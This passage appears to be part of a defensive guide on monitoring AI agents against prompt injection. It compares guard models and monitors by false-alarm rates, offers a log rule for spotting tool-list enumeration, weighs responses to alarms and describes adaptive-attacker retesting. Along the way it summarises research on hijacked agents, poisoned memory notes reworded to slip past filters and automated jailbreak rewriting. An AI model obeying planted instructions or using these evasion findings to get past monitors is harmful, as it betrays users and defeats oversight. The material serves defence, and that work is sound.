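A language model can judge whether a call makes sense for the task, even if the kind of attack is new. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, TS-Guard, to do this before each call runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call is connected to planted instructions, and rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe.

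The defender has to decide what to do with "controversial". In strict mode, the guard treats such calls as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The published accuracy figures make it possible to calculate how many safe calls each guard flagged on AgentDojo:

| Guard and mode | Unsafe calls flagged | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, strict | 89.5% | 7.4% |
| TS-Guard, loose | 52.8% | 0.8% |
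| GPT-4o, strict | 100% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o, loose | 99.1% | 20.9% |

GPT-4o's detection was perfect, but it also raised many false alarms. TS-Guard raised far fewer, but these rates are for single calls. If its mistakes were independent, TS-Guard in strict mode would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of ten-call sessions. Each check took an average of 1.36 seconds with TS-Guard, 1.98 with GPT-4o, and 8.75 with AGrail, a more elaborate guard that also uses GPT-4o.

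Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. It doesn't read the results of tool calls, so text planted there can't address it directly. For the shop's 100,000 sessions with ten attacks, the measured rates would mean:

| Monitor | Test | True alarms | False alarms |
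|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | AgentDojo | 7 | 29,297 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 9 | 17,298 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 9 | 3,800 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 9 | 31,297 |

AgentDrift is a collection of artificial traces, some designed to look suspicious without being attacks. The same monitor raised eight times as many false alarms on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, so the shop would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own sessions.

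The shop could also start with a rule that takes little compute and run a model only on the sessions that the rule flags. At the AgentDojo rates, the general rules followed by AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would leave about six true alarms and 1,100 false ones if the two made independent mistakes. In practice, a session that one monitor flags is likely to be flagged by the other, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

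### A rule for requests that list the tools

Some useful alarms detect preparation for an attack. For example, an attacker may ask the agent to list its tools and their arguments before trying to abuse them. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, gives a starter rule for detecting this in Sigma, a common format for rules that search security logs. The rule checks the agent's reply rather than the request, because people can word the request in countless ways. It looks for tool names such as send_email and tool-schema labels such as "parameters".

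A version for the shop could look like this:

```
search:  the agent's replies to customers
match:   at least two of check_voucher, check_recipient,
         read_record, send_message, "parameters":, "inputSchema":
exclude: the assistant that explains the tools to staff
alert:   on the second matching reply to one account in a day
```

An honest customer who asks "What can you help with?" should get an answer in ordinary words, which doesn't match. Requiring two terms and two replies reduces accidental alarms, but a complete leak in a single reply goes unreported. The shop could log the first match without alerting anyone. Maiorano's templates don't cover patterns over several requests, so the shop would have to write the counting part itself.

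The rule misses a reply that describes the tools in other words. Maiorano's rules for detecting a different attack, talking a model out of its restrictions, also show how much keywords can miss. The original keyword version caught none of 50 harmful prompts from an outside collection. A revised version caught 15 in a working log-search system and wrongly flagged two of 26 harmless prompts. Maiorano doesn't report a separate detection rate for the tool-list rule, so the shop should test it with its own paraphrases.

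### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how much harm the next call could do:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | A legitimate step fails | The call is irreversible or sends data out, and the rule is precise |
| Slow the calls | The customer waits | The attack needs many calls, as in enumeration |
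| Ask a person | Somebody's time and attention | The call is rare and costly, and its purpose is unclear |
| End the session | The task stays unfinished | Strong evidence shows that someone has hijacked the agent |

Slowing the agent does little against a leak that takes two calls, unless somebody investigates during the delay. Ending the session prevents a hijacked agent from looking for another route.

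When the monitor asks a person to approve a call, the right person depends on the threat. If the concern is planted text, the customer can say whether they want their address sent to a particular recipient. A malicious customer would approve the theft, so a member of staff should decide in that case. Either way, the harness should display the actual recipient and text, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe the call.

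The base rate helps determine which response to an alarm is worthwhile. The five general rules would raise about 4,200 false alarms for each true one. If a confirmation costs 10p in lost time and annoyance, asking for one at every alarm is worthwhile only if the average detected attack would cause a loss of more than about £420. If a staff review costs £2, the threshold is about £8,400. These figures assume that the response always stops the attack, so the real thresholds would be higher.

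Mou and colleagues compared ending the run with giving the agent feedback and letting it continue. Both methods used TS-Guard, and the agent used GPT-4o:

| Response on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Give feedback and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Giving the agent feedback stopped nearly as many attacks as ending the run did, and it let the agent complete twice as many tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended the run also had a separate filter for incoming text. In another test, with a different agent, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received the guard's full explanation and 26.0% when it received only the rating.

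A full explanation of a refusal can also help an attacker who reads it. *FORK* (2026) therefore trains a guard's refusal messages against such an attacker and bases them on what the authenticated user asked for.

### Retesting against an attacker who adapts

A fixed set of recorded attacks tests how a monitor handles attackers who don't know it is there, but real attackers can change their approach after each failure. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapted to the defence.

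*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested attacks in which an agent's memory falsely recorded that it had already carried out a safety step. One defence filtered memory notes by their wording. When the researchers reworded the false notes to get past it, at least 98% of the attempts on GPT-4o succeeded, with or without the filter. A defence that checked what the agent had done stopped all 300 attempts, though the true success rate could still be as high as 1.3%. In a separate experiment, a language model given the filter's warning signs searched for notes that would mislead the agent and pass the filter. The notes it found were ordinary sentences, which the filter couldn't have rejected without also rejecting genuine notes.

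Attackers don't need to know how a defence works if they can try again. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), automated attackers rewrote harmful requests after seeing the replies. One succeeded 98% of the time against an unprotected DeepSeek model and 80% to 98% of the time against four existing defences. The paper's new defence reduced its success rate to 18%. These attackers sought harmful answers rather than tool calls, so the rates may differ for an agent like the shop's.

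*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) applies the same idea to chains of tool calls, which it plans and checks much as STAC does. A model then rewrites its requests whenever the agent fails to follow them. The shop could run a similar test on an isolated copy of its system, with invented customers and vouchers:

1. Fix the monitor's rules and thresholds before the test begins.
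2. Give one group of testers only what a customer can see, and another group the full rules.
3. Let them revise their attempts after each failure, up to a set number of tries.
4. Record how many attacks succeed after one try, ten tries and a hundred, and whether each alarm came before the harm.
5. Run the monitor on a fresh set of legitimate sessions, including unusual ones such as staff testing printed vouchers.
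6. After every fix, repeat both parts with new attacks and new legitimate sessions.

The last step guards against fixes that only recognise the attacks that prompted them, and it exposes fixes that work by flagging more traces of every kind. The shop should repeat the test when it adds a tool or changes the agent's model, because either change can alter what normal traces look like.
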